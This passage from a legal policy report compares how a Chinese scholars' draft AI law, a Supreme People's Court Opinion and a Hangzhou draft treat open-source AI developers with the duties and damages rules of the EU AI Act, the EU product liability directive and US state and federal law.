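The Opinion is more cautious than Article 95 in most respects, but it goes further in one: a judge who applies the code-module rule can dismiss a Civil Code claim completely, while Article 95 does not affect such claims.

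The Opinion's general approach is closer to the Model AI Law's safe harbour, because developers have to do something to earn protection. This similarity doesn't show that the court borrowed from either group. Jiang Peishan says the drafting team started work in 2025, studied foreign law, and consulted local courts, industry, scholars and government departments, but mentions no academic draft.

The shared language is also weak evidence that the idea was adopted. The phrase 免费开源 ("free and open-source") is ordinary Chinese. Shen Weixing defended the Opinion with the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang Linghan had used the same slogan, but took it from coverage of the premier.

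### Hangzhou's draft and the pressure for tighter control

At the local level, Hangzhou, home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, published a draft regulation in August 2026 to promote its AI industry. It is the first in the country with a separate chapter on open source, according to Huang Jiahuan (2026), in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*. The chapter covers communities, foundations, licences, compliance certification and the evaluation of open-source talent. The city accepted comments until 27 August.

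The draft also contains an exemption mechanism for open-source data. The exemption would probably have little effect on private lawsuits, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for national statutes. A city can more easily promise not to punish a developer than stop an injured person from suing one. The draft would also introduce graded safety assessments for open-source technology, so open models would still face some oversight even in a city competing for AI companies.

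Support for tighter control comes partly from evidence about the models. In early 2025, Cisco found that DeepSeek's model did not block a single harmful prompt in its tests, according to Just Security. Delegates at that year's session of the national legislature and its advisory body called for stronger law on AI security breaches. Just Security concluded that light governance of open-source AI was ending. Scholars including Zhang Linghan have since pressed for graded rules too.

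On liability, the Opinion has mostly taken the opposite approach. But Article 2 could also justify stricter treatment, since it tells judges to consider both how risks spread and who can control them. A judge might decide that a developer that knows it can never recall a model should test it more thoroughly before release.

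## How does the exemption compare with European and American rules?

The European Union gives open-source AI less relief than the scholars' draft would, and it gives the largest open-source models none. The United States appears to have no statute that exempts open models from liability.

A law can help the developer of an open model by waiving regulatory duties, such as testing the model and keeping records, or by limiting the damages the developer pays when the model harms someone. In the scholars' draft, Article 95 mainly waives duties and Article 90 limits damages. The EU covers duties in the AI Act and damages in a separate directive on defective products.

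### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained network by itself, while a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot with a user interface.

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences. It resembles Article 95 of the Chinese draft, but it does not cover high-risk systems, practices the Act bans, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. Osborne (2025) points out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that this leaves only systems with minimal or no risk, which have no obligations under the Act anyway.

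The relief for models is more useful. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open models are exempt from the two documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Article 54(6) would also help a Chinese laboratory, because it spares open-model providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

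The EU grants this relief mainly because an open release already makes public much of what the documentation would contain. But a release does not necessarily reveal the training data or how the developer respected copyright, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, so the duties on those two subjects remain. The Chinese drafters relied more on the developer's lack of control after release, an argument that could justify waiving very different duties.

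None of the Act's relief for models applies to those that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. According to Osborne, 25 models had passed that threshold by February 2025. Their providers must test them against deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking. Recital 104 states that openness alone does not justify an exemption from these obligations. That is sensible, because publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer. Under Article 95 of the Chinese draft, a free open model of any size would be exempt.

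### What counts as open-source and free in Europe?

The scholars' draft doesn't define "free" or "open-source", whereas the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both in detail. Under the guidelines, anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, including at least the model's capabilities and limitations. The draft's Article 95 has no disclosure condition, although the Supreme People's Court Opinion does for code modules.

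A licence does not count as open-source in Europe if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 2 licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. But the European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions, so a licence that prohibits using the model to design weapons could count as open-source there, even though the Open Source Initiative would reject it.

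A developer loses the relief if it charges commercial users, forces people to buy support, or offers the model only on its own website with paid access or advertisements. It also loses the relief if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. It can still charge for optional extras. Zhipu could probably publish a model for free and still charge for access through its own servers, and the laboratory in the restaurant example could sell its support contract. The Chinese draft leaves both cases uncertain.

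Companies that adapt an open model usually do not take on the duties of a model provider. Under the Commission's guideline, they do so only if the additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. Training a small add-on like those in the Ultraman case would use far less, though the company might still have duties for the system it built.

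University researchers could be worse off under the EU's AI Act than under the Chinese draft, which exempts scientific research as well as free open-source AI. The AI Act also has a research exemption, but Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that it does not cover publishing a model on a site like Hugging Face. Even a free release can count as placing a model on the market if it is part of a "commercial activity", a term whose meaning is not settled.

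The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the Act differently. But the Commission can enforce the model rules, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model, though for open weights this would mostly stop new downloads from the official page.

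### The 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the main open-source exemptions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the wording of Article 2(12), and the Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 53.

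The amendment bans marketing any AI system, including an open one, that is intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

Under a recital to the amendment, if people get around the safeguards after release, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system. The recital expressly mentions open-source release as a factor to consider. The provider of an open system therefore has to prevent abuse before release, while it still has control, but need not do the impossible afterwards. This fits the Chinese drafters' argument about control better than Article 95 does.

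The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the supplier will give. It exempts suppliers of free open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A laboratory cannot easily sign such agreements, or the contracts that Article 90 of the Chinese draft requires, when it doesn't know who has downloaded its model.

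### Duties in the United States

American duties for AI developers come mostly from the states, and they depend more on size than on openness. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) called California's SB 1047 arguably the strictest AI regulation at the time. The legislature passed the bill after ten major revisions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, which alarmed open-source developers. The final text limited this duty to copies under the developer's control.

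A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than 500 million US dollars in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy and modify it.

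New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also targets the developers of the largest models. A university that publishes a modest open model is unlikely to be affected by either law. A company that publishes a very large one would have duties under both, but none under Article 95 of the Chinese draft if the model qualified as free and open-source.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left the decision to release them to developers. It is a policy document and does not change anyone's liability.

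### Damages in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. The German parliament held the first reading of its bill in March 2026 and planned for the law to take effect on the same date, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

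Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software on a public repository does not by itself make the supply commercial, and supply by a non-profit organisation is not normally commercial either. Supply does become commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility, and a company can also be acting commercially when it gives software away.

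Suppose a European manufacturer builds a free open model into a home robot, and a defect in the model makes the robot burn its owner. The manufacturer has to pay. Volunteers who had released the model as a hobby would owe nothing under the directive, according to one of its recitals. But if a company had released it to win customers for its paid services, a court might consider the release commercial. The company could then be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the owner could claim the whole sum from either the company or the manufacturer.

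The directive is much harsher on commercial laboratories than Article 90, because it can make them jointly liable without knowledge or fault. It also avoids much of Choi's objection to charitable immunity, because giving software away is not enough to qualify for the exclusion.

The laboratory can still try to prove that the defect came from the robot's design, or that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific knowledge of the time. It might also argue that weights are not a product, since the recitals exclude information and "the mere source code of software". That argument seems weak for a model that a robot runs, but no court has had a chance to rule on it under the new directive.

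A licence disclaimer would not protect the laboratory from a claim by the robot's owner, because Article 15 bars contracts from limiting liability to injured people. A small software company can get some protection if the manufacturer agrees not to try to recover the damages from it. This seems a better way to help small developers than exempting every open-source company from liability, because the injured person can still claim compensation.

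The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. The restaurant owner in the earlier example could not use it to recover lost sales. Such a claim would depend on national law, which usually requires fault.

The European Commission also tried to make those claims easier, proposing an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have strengthened claimants' procedural position. In February 2025 it announced that it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The scholars' draft is more generous to victims because it reverses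 the burden of proof for critical AI, but this doesn't extend to victims of free open models.

### Damages in the United States

The United States appears to have had no liability shield for open-source AI in 2025, since American think tanks were still asking for one. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. It might protect a site that hosts models, but it is much less likely to protect the laboratory that trained them.

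An injured person therefore has to rely on ordinary tort law, which varies by state. To win a negligence claim, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer of an open model would often argue that someone else's misuse was the real cause, especially if that person had removed the safeguards. This argument is less convincing if the misuse was easy to foresee before release.

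Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but mainly to commercial sellers and distributors, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Character.AI ran the service itself, so the decision gives little guidance on whether a laboratory that only posts model weights could face such claims.

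Open-source licences usually provide software "as is" and disclaim all liability. The disclaimer may stop a company that downloaded a model from suing its developer, but it does not normally bind an injured bystander who never accepted the licence. Even between the developer and the company, courts may refuse to enforce the disclaimer in cases of gross negligence.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, but only if the developers publish information about how the models work. The Supreme People's Court Opinion also makes relief depend on disclosure.

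In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. The proposal is the closest American counterpart to Article 90, but it is only a recommendation and also covers closed models.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Relief for open models | Conditions | Largest models | If the developer charges | Legal force |
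|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties:** scholars' draft, Article 95 | All duties in the draft | "Free and open-source", undefined | Exempt | Relief probably lost | None |
| **Duties:** EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 54 | Two documentation duties and the EU representative | Open licence and public weights, architecture and usage information | No relief | Relief lost, except for optional extras | In force |
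| **Duties:** California's SB 53 | None | Not applicable | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | No difference | In force |
| **Damages:** scholars' draft, Article 90 | Joint liability for derived AI | "Open-source", undefined | Same relief | Relief kept | None |
| **Damages:** EU product liability directive | Liability without fault | Supply outside commercial activity | Same relief | Relief lost | Products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
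| **Damages:** American tort law | No special exemption | Not applicable | Same rules | Product liability becomes more likely | In force |

### The dispute over Chinese open models

These differences matter abroad because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning that they won't pay to use a model on a Chinese company's servers. Publishing the weights lets American customers run the model themselves.

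The United States has little control over open-weight models. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the government issued in January 2025, would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models. It did not restrict published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted to banning open-weight models from certain countries or requiring labels that name the country of origin. A ban might keep Chinese models out of large companies and government offices, but it would be hard to enforce against copies people have already downloaded and modified.

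Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei see open models as a way to spread Chinese standards. In their 2026 article on open weights, they argue that countries using these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

The argument is more plausible for technical standards than for law. A country that builds its services on Qwen may adopt compatible tools and file formats, and perhaps Chinese chips. But a permissive licence doesn't oblige anyone to follow Chinese regulations or copy them into domestic law, and users can retrain a model to remove behaviour they dislike.

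There is no good evidence that the drafters had this aim. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei were not in the drafting group, and they published their article two years after the draft. The drafters defended the exemption by pointing to developers' lack of control and the needs of China's own industry.

The exemption would also have little legal effect abroad. The AI Act applies to Chinese providers that place models on the EU market, and a European court would usually decide a product-liability claim under the law of a country connected to the victim or the damage, not Chinese law. The victim may still struggle to collect anything from a laboratory in China. Since the AI Act does not require the provider of an ordinary open model to have a representative in Europe, the victim will often find it easiest to pursue the European company that built the model into its product.
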